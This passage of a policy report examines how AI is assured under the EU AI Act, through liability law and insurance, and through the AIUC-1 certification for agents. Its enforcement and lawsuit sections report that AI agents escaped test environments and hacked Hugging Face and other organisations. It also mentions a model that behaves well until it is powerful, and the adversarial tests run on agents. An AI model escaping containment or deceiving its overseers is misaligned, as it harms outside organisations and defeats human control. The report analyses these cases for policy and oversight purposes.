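The legal deadline applied to companies but not to the people writing the standards. The Commission can request standards, comment on drafts and reject the results, but it says it cannot interfere in their technical content. It can also write its own "common specifications" if no suitable standard exists. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

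The EU could have kept the August 2026 date, since the requirements don't legally depend on the standards. But developers would have had to guess what the law meant by adequate accuracy, and biometric developers, with no harmonised standards to follow, would have needed notified bodies that hardly existed. The postponement was reasonable in those circumstances, but it let a private committee's timetable determine when a public law took effect. Companies that wanted later rules benefited from the slow drafting, although the causes Smith lists are enough to explain it without anyone stalling.

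American states and cities avoided this problem with boilers and electrical goods by mostly copying standards that engineers already used. The EU passed its law first and then asked for standards on matters such as bias and human oversight, where engineers had much less experience. The delay suggests that lawmakers should check whether usable tests exist before they set a deadline. It is weaker evidence that government experts would have worked faster, because a public agency would have faced the same technical questions.

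### Too few notified bodies

National authorities had probably designated few or no notified bodies under the Act by late 2026. *Article 35* (European Commission) requires the Commission to publish a list of these bodies. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first body accredited to assess biometric AI. An accredited firm can't issue certificates under the Act until a national authority has also designated it as a notified body.

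Governments have contributed to the shortage. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law only in July 2026. TÜV-Verband, which represents testing firms that hope to do this work, called for much faster accreditation and notification in *KI-MIG*.

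Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that designation might not begin until early 2027, which could leave little time to certify medical AI products before the August 2028 deadline. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a software vendor's announcement, cites a Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies said that an ordinary medical certificate takes more than 13 months. If a medical AI product's certificate took 13 months, its assessor would have to be ready by early July 2027 to meet the deadline. A designation process that started in February would therefore have to finish in about five months.

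To prevent a gap, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices and other products also check the AI inside them, if their existing approval shows that they meet certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This makes sense as a temporary measure, but a firm that is good at testing pacemakers may have little experience of testing a neural network by attacking it.

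### How a notified body missed fake breast implants

Notified bodies have long worked in other industries, where their most notorious failure involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. It was approved to use medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled many implants with a cheaper industrial gel. PIP's notified body, the large German testing firm TÜV Rheinland, certified the company's quality system until French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

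TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It didn't inspect the company's business records or have any implants tested. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, later argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. TÜV had mainly checked whether PIP had a suitable quality system, and PIP was able to show that it did. A notified body that tested a few implants from hospitals would have had a much better chance of catching the fraud.

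A French court sent PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud, but the company was bankrupt. Its insurance covered only operations in France, so it was little help to foreign patients. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU discrimination law did not apply to that limit. Many women therefore sued TÜV, which could afford to pay.

In 2017, the Court of Justice ruled in Schmitt's case that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court also ruled that national law determines when a careless notified body must compensate patients. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

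Other claims got further. In 2020 the same German court accepted that notified bodies could in principle be liable to patients, and sent a health insurer's claim back to a lower court. French courts disagreed for years. In 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. Liability did eventually threaten TÜV's finances, but far too late to improve the inspections it made during the fraud.

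In 2013 the EU tightened its supervision of the notified bodies that assess medical devices and recommended surprise audits. A 2017 regulation made these audits compulsory at least once every five years and required assessors to test samples of finished devices. Teams that include experts from the Commission and other countries now help vet notified bodies. Underwriters Laboratories had adopted similar methods before the First World War.

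The AI Act applies only some of these lessons. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance and periodically audit a developer's quality system, and they may run further tests during those audits. But Annex VII doesn't require any unannounced audits. Medical AI will benefit from the stricter medical rules, but the developer of a face-recognition system could know about every visit in advance. It could show the assessor a carefully made version of the system and sell a different one, much as PIP documented one recipe and used another in production.

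### External evaluators for general-purpose models

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

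A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, civil society and others. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, according to the Omnibus, but developers may rely on the Code to show that they comply. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

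The Code's safety chapter covers four main dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, a developer must have both its own staff and independent external evaluators test it for these risks. The external evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect trade secrets. The Code suggests that 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations.

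A developer can go without external evaluators in two situations. In the first, the new model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has already been through the process. The developer has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant capability tests, so a flagship model much more capable than its predecessor should not qualify, though a smaller, cheaper version might. In the second, the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat its own results as less certain when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

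The second exception is understandable because skilled evaluators are scarce, but a developer may also find none because it offers low pay or difficult terms. The developer must justify the absence of external evaluators in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the effect of the exception depends largely on how critically officials read that report.

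The Code has no licensing system for evaluators, and developers choose their own. But developers must not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests. After release, developers must give suitable outside researchers free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safety restrictions, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Evaluation under the Code is much closer than a SOC 2 audit to a test of whether the product is dangerous.

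### The Commission's first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, ask for access to a model's source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

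These powers may soon be tested on OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026 both companies disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. External evaluation can evidently create risks too. The cause in Anthropic's case was a configuration mistake at Irregular, an outside firm that helps test its models, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

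In October, the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. They replied on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month, or possibly in January. The Commission officially confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the answers.

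The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers say this covers the incidents. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. The Act also requires developers to manage systemic risks that arise from a model's development, which helps the Commission's case. If the companies win, the Commission will have little control over some of the most dangerous tests, since developers often run them before release.

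These incidents show how a public regulator can respond to a problem, but not that its supervision can uncover one, because the Commission learned of them after the companies had made them public. An insurer or auditor could have asked the same questions, but a client that disliked the questions could have switched to another firm.

### The argument over the EU's model

The main attraction of the EU's model is that companies can't easily avoid it, because they have to meet the Act's requirements to sell in the EU. The same rules apply in all 27 member states, so a company can follow one set of standards. Assessors can't compete by offering an easier standard of their own, although they can still compete by applying the common one less strictly. Developers have to report serious incidents to the authorities, which could provide the records that cyber insurers never managed to collect.

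Critics can point out that the EU's high-risk rules haven't started, so they haven't yet helped anyone who applies for a job through a biased hiring tool. New York's law is weak, but it has produced some published results. The EU may also struggle to keep its standards current. If the committee takes years to agree on a first version and leaves the consultation comments for a second, AI developers could be following outdated methods and still have full legal protection.

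Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of the standards. The Commission replied that technical standards need industry's expertise, and that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21 in a March 2025 questionnaire. It added that a small-business association chairs the group responsible for the risk-management and quality-management standards.

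That majority may be less reassuring than it seems, because an "independent" expert could be a consultant with industry clients. The number of seats also doesn't show who drafts the standards. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while ANEC, the European consumers' body for standards, receives about €1.4m a year from the EU to cover all products, not only AI.

Outsiders can't tell how much the industry influences the standards, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the employers of the experts who draft them, and even the Commission says it doesn't have access to this information. EU courts have ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has a right to read them. The Commission argues that this right begins only once it has cited a standard, so the drafts and minutes can stay private. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the experts' employers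 made public, along with the clients of those who work as consultants. This would let people check the industry's influence without slowing the drafting much.

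## Liability and insurance for AI harms

The EU AI Act is meant to prevent harm, while the market route begins after harm has occurred, when a court makes a developer pay and insurers start to consider how careful each developer is. In late 2026 the main American cases against AI developers were still undecided, and many large insurers were trying to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

### What a victim has to prove

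Suppose a shop's chatbot leaves out a step when telling a customer how to install a washing machine, and the resulting flood ruins the flat below. The neighbour has no contract with the chatbot's developer, so any claim against the developer has to rest on tort law, the general law of accidents and other wrongs.

The usual claim is negligence. The neighbour must prove that the developer had a duty to take reasonable care and failed to, and that this failure caused the damage. Proving the failure is hard when an industry has few settled practices. According to law professor Gabriel Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, AI developers are currently liable only if they skipped well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm. The neighbour would also need the chatbot's records, which the developer holds, and the developer could blame the customer for fitting the hose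 badly.

A product liability claim concerns whether the product was defective, not whether its maker was careless. But in many American states, someone claiming a defective design must show that a reasonable safer design existed, which raises much the same question of whether the maker took reasonable care. The chatbot must also count as a product. CSIS cites a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that UK law mostly treats AI as a service or as digital content. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. It withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

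Under strict liability, the neighbour would only have to prove that the chatbot's instructions caused the flood. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Advice about washing machines is unlikely to qualify, but the argument is stronger for tests of AI agents that can break into other companies' computers.

The liability rule affects how much insurance a developer needs. In the earlier example, a developer faced a 1% yearly chance of a $500m loss, and a $2m safeguard cut the expected loss from $5m to $2.5m. That example assumed strict liability, under which the developer pays whenever the loss occurs. Under negligence, a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing, and victims would bear the remaining $2.5m expected loss. The developer would need insurance mainly for legal fees and the chance that a court wrongly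 found it careless.

Trout prefers liability without proof of fault for AI catastrophes, because insurers would then gain more from preventing accidents than from hiding evidence of carelessness. He points to the American workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, which made employers clearly liable for injuries. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though machinery also improved in that period.

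Victims who do have a contract may recover even less. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other model providers use similar terms. If the refund agent's developer pays $300,000 a year for the underlying model and a flaw in that model costs it $20m, the developer can recover at most $300,000 under such a clause. Its own contracts may then pass the remaining loss on to the shops.

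### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident in which its agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. The complaint also says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that counts losses of control rather than confirmed attacks.

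The suit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

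Bonta wants the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments. He also wants OpenAI to return money it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count far more violations, and the forfeited profits could be much larger, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter most.

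The suit is therefore public enforcement and doesn't directly test liability for harm. Bonta isn't seeking compensation for Hugging Face, so he doesn't have to quantify its losses. This makes it easier to act on near misses. CSIS reports that the agents touched no customer data, and a private plaintiff with small losses has little reason to bring an expensive case. But a victory for Bonta would do little to involve insurers. Section 533.5 of California's Insurance Code bars them from paying penalties or restitution in unfair-competition suits brought by the Attorney General, so they have no reason to inspect a developer to avoid those costs.

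The case could still help private victims by uncovering evidence. In Myrow (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that exchanging evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that a settlement could prevent this. Evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack would be particularly useful to anyone suing for negligence.

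Two other suits come closer to testing liability. Florida's attorney general sued in June over ChatGPT's risks to the public and is seeking damages on claims that include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September a public-interest nonprofit sued to hold OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face attack itself, according to Atkins's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (2026). Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100m worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the request.

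### Exclusions and specialist policies

Many American insurers use standard wording from Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which since January 2026 has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because the person suing said that AI was involved. Other insurers may never use the exclusions they have filed. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to.

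Verisk is also drafting exclusions for AI agents. For now, most cover for agents is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes them. CSIS cites a July 2026 report, co-written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is silent. Silent cover may compensate a victim, but an insurer that hasn't considered the risk won't ask for an audit.

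The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight common types of business policy. It found that the policy excluded the risk in 90 of the 112 combinations. This count overstates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. For example, at least one type of policy covered each of physical injury, privacy breaches and discrimination by hiring tools.

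A small specialist market is growing alongside the exclusions:

| Insurer | What it covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI tool that performs worse than an agreed level | Munich Re evaluated one insured tool, for mortgage screening, itself |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations | Up to $25m per customer |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50m; requires certification to AIUC-1, with outside tests every quarter |
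| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| HSB | Injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by AI | For small and medium businesses |

HSB, the former boiler insurer, is now part of Munich Re. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that one of HSB's examples of a likely claim is water damage caused by a chatbot's instructions for installing an appliance, much like the neighbour's flood. Of the policies in the table, AIUC's most clearly requires an outside assessment. Underwriters at Beazley, another insurer, ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI. Questionnaires cost less than tests, but the ones cyber insurers used missed a great deal.

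The largest developers need far more cover than specialist insurers sell. OpenAI has reportedly arranged cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5bn, from its own funds to settle with authors over pirated books.

In a paper sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, CSIS warns that the lack of insurance cover could slow the adoption of AI. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber insurance.

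### Why few companies order outside audits

If insurers rarely require an outside audit, developers need another reason to buy one. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that demand comes from regulation, liability or market expectations and remains too low. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, summarises five reasons why demand is low. Wahl's employer, Armilla, sells AI insurance and would benefit from more demand.

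- Many companies don't know what could go wrong with their AI.
- Others know the risks but haven't heard of independent auditors.
- Some are waiting for governments to settle on consistent rules.
- Developers worry that auditors will expose their models or trade secrets.
- Large developers already have their own testers.

The Partnership's study drew partly on a workshop with people in the field, so the list is a good guide to what they think holds buyers back, but it doesn't show how much each reason matters. Better information could remove the first two reasons, but a developer that fully understands its product's faults may be even less willing to show them to an outsider. Buyers are least likely to request monitoring after a product's release, according to Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*. Underwriters Laboratories did this kind of monitoring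 through its factory visits.

The Partnership expects insurance to increase demand for audits eventually, but says it is "not a ready-made lever". Insurers need reliable audits before they can reward careful developers, but auditors can't afford to grow until they get business from insurers' customers. Governments could break this deadlock by requiring independent assessments of the AI they buy. A large public contract could pay for audits even if no insurer offered a discount.

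### A developer that cannot pay

A developer has less reason to be careful if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose the developer in the worked example has $100m in assets. The expected harm is still $5m a year, but the developer would go bankrupt after losing $100m, so its own expected cost is only 0.01 × $100m = $1m a year.

The $2m safeguard halves the risk, which prevents $2.5m of expected harm but saves the developer only $0.5m, so a developer that cares only about money won't buy it. It won't want full insurance either, because the fair premium would be $5m, and most of that would cover damages the developer could never pay itself.

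A law could require the developer to carry insurance, but a small policy wouldn't be enough. Halving the risk saves 0.5% of what the developer and insurer would together have to pay, so that amount must be at least $440m to justify spending $2.2m on the safeguard and its audit. The developer's assets provide $100m, so the policy must cover at least $340m. A $50m policy would raise the total saving to only $0.75m a year, less than the cost of the safeguard and audit. Even $500m of cover would not help unless the premium fell when the developer added the safeguard.

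### Rare, huge and simultaneous losses

Insurance works best when many customers face similar risks and their accidents are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1m to a faulty AI refund agent. It should expect ten claims a year, or $10m. If the failures are independent, it will face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so $20m would almost always cover the year's claims.

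Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw makes them all fail together. The average cost is still $10m a year, but the bill in a bad year is $1bn. The insurer must have that money available, and investors will want to be paid for tying it up. If they want an extra 5% a year, the fair premium rises from about $11,000 per shop to about $60,000, although no shop is more likely to suffer a loss. Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, has warned that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

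Rare losses are a separate difficulty. As with the five developers discussed earlier, a decade without a disaster is weak evidence that a safeguard works. Known AI losses also vary widely. CSIS lists cases ranging from C$812 for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement, which is more than a million times as much. An insurer that averaged such cases would have little idea what the next claim would cost.

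### Putting insurers in the referee's place

Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that compulsory liability insurance would produce better safety checks than auditors whom developers choose and pay. He compares paid AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated, which pressured them to be lenient.

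An insurer also competes for clients, but it loses money if it underestimates a client's risk. It could employ the same experts as an audit firm or hire an independent firm to test its clients' models. Developers would renew their policies each year, and a major change, such as training a new frontier model, would require a new assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, but it wouldn't need to judge which models are safe.

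Underwriters Laboratories is an awkward example for Weil, because it remained reliable after manufacturers began paying for its work in 1916. He replies that people who buy electrical goods want to protect themselves, whereas a rogue AI agent may harm a company that never bought it. The difference is real, but an electrical fire can also spread to a neighbour's house. Fire insurers probably helped to protect those neighbours by insisting on approved materials, which supports Weil's broader argument.

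The government's job would be harder than Trout suggests. In the worked example, a legal minimum of $100m would leave the safeguard unprofitable, while $400m would make it worthwhile. To choose between these amounts, officials would need a rough estimate of how much harm the developer might cause. They would also have to decide whether a developer could use a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Trout expects the largest developers to prefer captives, which aren't independent enough to restrain their owners.

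### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that insurance premiums won't reflect the risk of the worst catastrophes. An insurer has little more reason than a paid auditor to worry about a disaster that would bankrupt both the insurer and the developer. Weil has separately proposed that courts award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked a catastrophe.

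Suppose careless testing of agents has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $1tn of damage. The expected harm is $10m a year, but no developer could pay $1tn. It also causes an accident with $5m of damage about once every 50 years. If a court added $500m to the damages for each such accident, the developer's expected extra cost would also be $10m a year (0.02 × $500m). The developer would then have the right incentive to improve its testing, if it could pay the $500m.

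The two proposals therefore partly depend on each other. Compulsory insurance could make sure there was money to pay punitive damages, and the prospect of those damages would make insurers care about near misses. But some states, including California, don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so lawmakers would have to change that rule. Judges would also need a credible estimate of the 1 in 100,000 chance, and experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards much larger than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 100 times as large.

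Insurance has the advantage of charging a developer before anyone is hurt. Weil adds that better containment and monitoring would reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes, so accurate premiums for ordinary losses could also help prevent catastrophes. This seems likely for agents that escape from tests, but less convincing for dangers that cause no ordinary claims, such as a model that behaves well until it has enough power to do serious damage.

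### Objections to compulsory insurance

Critics often point out that insurers have no long record of AI losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear plants before they had such records, and that they can charge more when they are unsure. According to Trout, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years.

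That success is encouraging, but AI models change much faster than reactors, which stay much the same for decades. Developers also restrict access to some of their most capable models, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re complains that insurers then have to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Weil wants insurers to charge secretive developers more, so that openness saves them money. This could work if the law required developers to carry insurance.

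There may also be too little insurance available. The $340m policy in the worked example is already larger than the one OpenAI reportedly obtained. If a developer can't afford its premium and has to slow down, Weil considers this a sign that the system is working. That is reasonable when the premium reflects the danger, but if insurers refuse everyone because they can't assess the risk, the law would stop safe projects along with dangerous ones. Trout suggests that developers could form a mutual, an insurer they own together, and that the government could require insurers to provide cover jointly if the mutual failed.

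Investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and earn a high return, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which Weil co-wrote, estimates that five large developers paying $10m a year each could support a fund of $350m to $500m. Each year, the developers would pay 10% to 14% of the fund, although investors would expect to lose only 2%. A serious AI disaster would probably also lower technology share prices, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at once.

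Even that fund would be tiny compared with the losses from the worst disasters. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16tn. One response is to make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as nuclear operators do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that developers would then monitor one another and share safety research. Trout (2024) instead proposes compulsory government insurance, with a fee for each large training run based on the computing power used. A fee based only on computing power wouldn't reward safeguards, just as a premium based only on scale wouldn't.

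The most troubling objection is that insurers may price risk without reducing it, as they did for years with cyberattacks. Weil uses the financial crisis as an argument against paid auditors, but it also gives reason to doubt insurers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, notes that insurers covered complex mortgage investments they didn't understand. They had their own money at stake, yet some needed government bailouts.

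Weil concedes that having money at stake isn't enough. He wants insurers to hold adequate capital and developers to pay part of each loss themselves. He also wants the law to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and to hold them liable for false ones. Trout adds that cyber insurers have started to scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires. An AI insurer could send the refund agent new fraudulent requests every week and raise the premium when too many succeeded. This would work only if the insurer had access to the live agent and the client couldn't avoid the tests by switching to an insurer that didn't run them.

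## AIUC-1: a standard for AI agents written by an insurance start-up

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to run most of the process from lawsuit to standard as one business. It writes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, tests agents against it, issues certificates, and arranges insurance for developers that pass. AIUC requires a developer's agent to undergo test attacks before the developer can buy a policy, whereas cyber insurers mostly relied on questionnaires.

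### The company and its argument

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15m from backers led by the technology investor Nat Friedman. Fortune (2025) lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the other backers. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company had raised another $40m by September 2026.

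The founders explained their plan in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Nathan Labenz, has invested in the company. They argue that insurance, standards and audits each need the other two. Insurers need an agreed list of good practices and an audit to tell developers apart, and developers accept both to get cover. Dattani adds that insurers have reason to set requirements at about the right level, since they would sell few policies if the rules were too strict and pay too many claims if the rules were too lax.

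Insurers have few past AI losses to learn from, so AIUC offers them test results, which Dattani says they can feed directly into their pricing models. Suppose the refund agent pays 5 of 1,000 fraudulent requests in a test. If fraudsters send 20,000 requests a year for $200 each, the expected loss is 0.005 × 20,000 × $200 = $20,000. But the test supplies only the failure rate. The insurer still has to guess how many requests fraudsters will send, and fraudsters will send more of the kinds that succeed.

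### What the standard asks for

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, which Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes:

| Area | Main concerns |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks, access to customer data, training on data without permission |
| Security | Attempts to trick the agent or break into it |
| Safety | Harmful outputs, and human review of those the system flags |
| Reliability | Invented facts and unauthorised use of tools |
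| Accountability | Named owners, approval procedures, plans for failures, checks on suppliers |
| Society | Cyberattacks, other misuse, and threats to national security |

Individual requirements can be very short, such as "limit agent data collection" and "prevent AI cyber misuse", according to agent-security-harness' *AIUC-1 Pre-Certification*, a page from the makers of a free testing tool. Auditors look for specific safeguards under each requirement, such as a filter that checks the agent's answers against reliable documents.

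AIUC consulted more than 500 people at companies that use AI, and Kvist says they agreed on most topics remarkably easily. One reason is that the standard leaves the hardest question, whether an agent performs well enough, to the buyer. Kvist explains that much of the standard concerns disclosure of how the agent performed, because a hospital and a retailer can accept different risks. An expert buyer may prefer this to a fixed limit, but a small shop may see the certificate and assume that somebody else has set a safe limit on fraudulent refunds.

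AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision added controls for agents that speak, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). The SOC 2 criteria change far more slowly, and their AI revisions won't apply until the end of 2027.

### From scoping to certificate

Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, went through the process in 2026 with the accounting firm Sensiba as its auditor. The usual process takes four to eight weeks:

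1. The developer chooses which agent to certify.
2. AIUC compares the developer's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
3. AIUC helps the developer fill the gaps. A large customer needed only a few hours of its engineers' time, while a start-up with two or three employees needed much more help.
4. AIUC attacks the agent with prompts based on real incidents and new research. AI runs the tests and analyses the results, and people make the final check. The developer usually fixes what went wrong and AIUC tests again.
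5. The auditor examines the evidence, including the agent's working code, settings and logs, and writes a report.
6. AIUC issues a certificate that lasts 12 months, and repeats the technical tests every three months.

AIUC also used Cresta's audit to test Sensiba, which it had provisionally accredited in the summer. It watched the firm carry out the audit before granting full accreditation, which Sensiba (2026) announced in November. Schellman (2026) had become the first authorised auditor in February. Both firms also sell SOC 2 reports, so clients can combine some of the work.

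The developer pays for this, usually a five- or six-figure sum each year. The buyer gets some of what a safety audit needs, because AIUC attacks the agent itself and the auditor can see how it works in practice. But the security executive Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone may be enough for some controls on safety and society. He also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit and a lot can change between audits.

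The developer's choice of scope also matters. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announces the certification of a voice company whose customers have deployed more than three million agents. Each customer can give its agents different instructions, so a platform that resists fraud in AIUC's tests could still power a refund agent that a shop has told to "always keep the customer happy". AIUC is experimenting with certificates for a single customer's setup, which would give the shop much better evidence about its own agent.

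The number of tests also varies. ElevenLabs underwent more than 5,000 simulations, while KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for an agent that interviews KPMG staff and records their expertise. That agent may well need fewer tests, but a total doesn't show how few may cover each risk. If 150 of 900 tests concerned one kind of fraud, an agent that fails such tests 1% of the time would have a 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 22% chance of passing all 150. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't remove the risk.

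### The joint offering with the accountants

In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountancy body, announced that it was working with AIUC on a joint certification. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) says it combines the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 checks. According to Bramwell, the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It is still in a pilot phase, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

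The shops can use a SOC 2 report to check whether the refund agent's developer controls access to their data. AIUC-1 adds tests of whether the agent can be tricked. The shops need both, because even if the agent refuses every fraudulent request, a former employee of the developer might still be able to log in and switch off the fraud filter.

The AICPA also brings a large network of licensed accountants and a reputation that a start-up can't build in a year. That could make the certificate much more common, for better or worse. AICPA peer reviewers can catch an accountant who copies risk assessments from one client to the next, but reviewing the accountant's files won't by itself show whether AIUC's attacks were a good test.

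### Whether certified agents cause fewer losses

AIUC's published results are self-reported and come from tests. Kvist says that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round, and that the rate often falls by 90% after the developer adds safeguards. In the worst case, the rate would fall from 25% to 2.5%. These figures describe striking improvements rather than the average customer's results, and AIUC helped make the fixes that it then tested.

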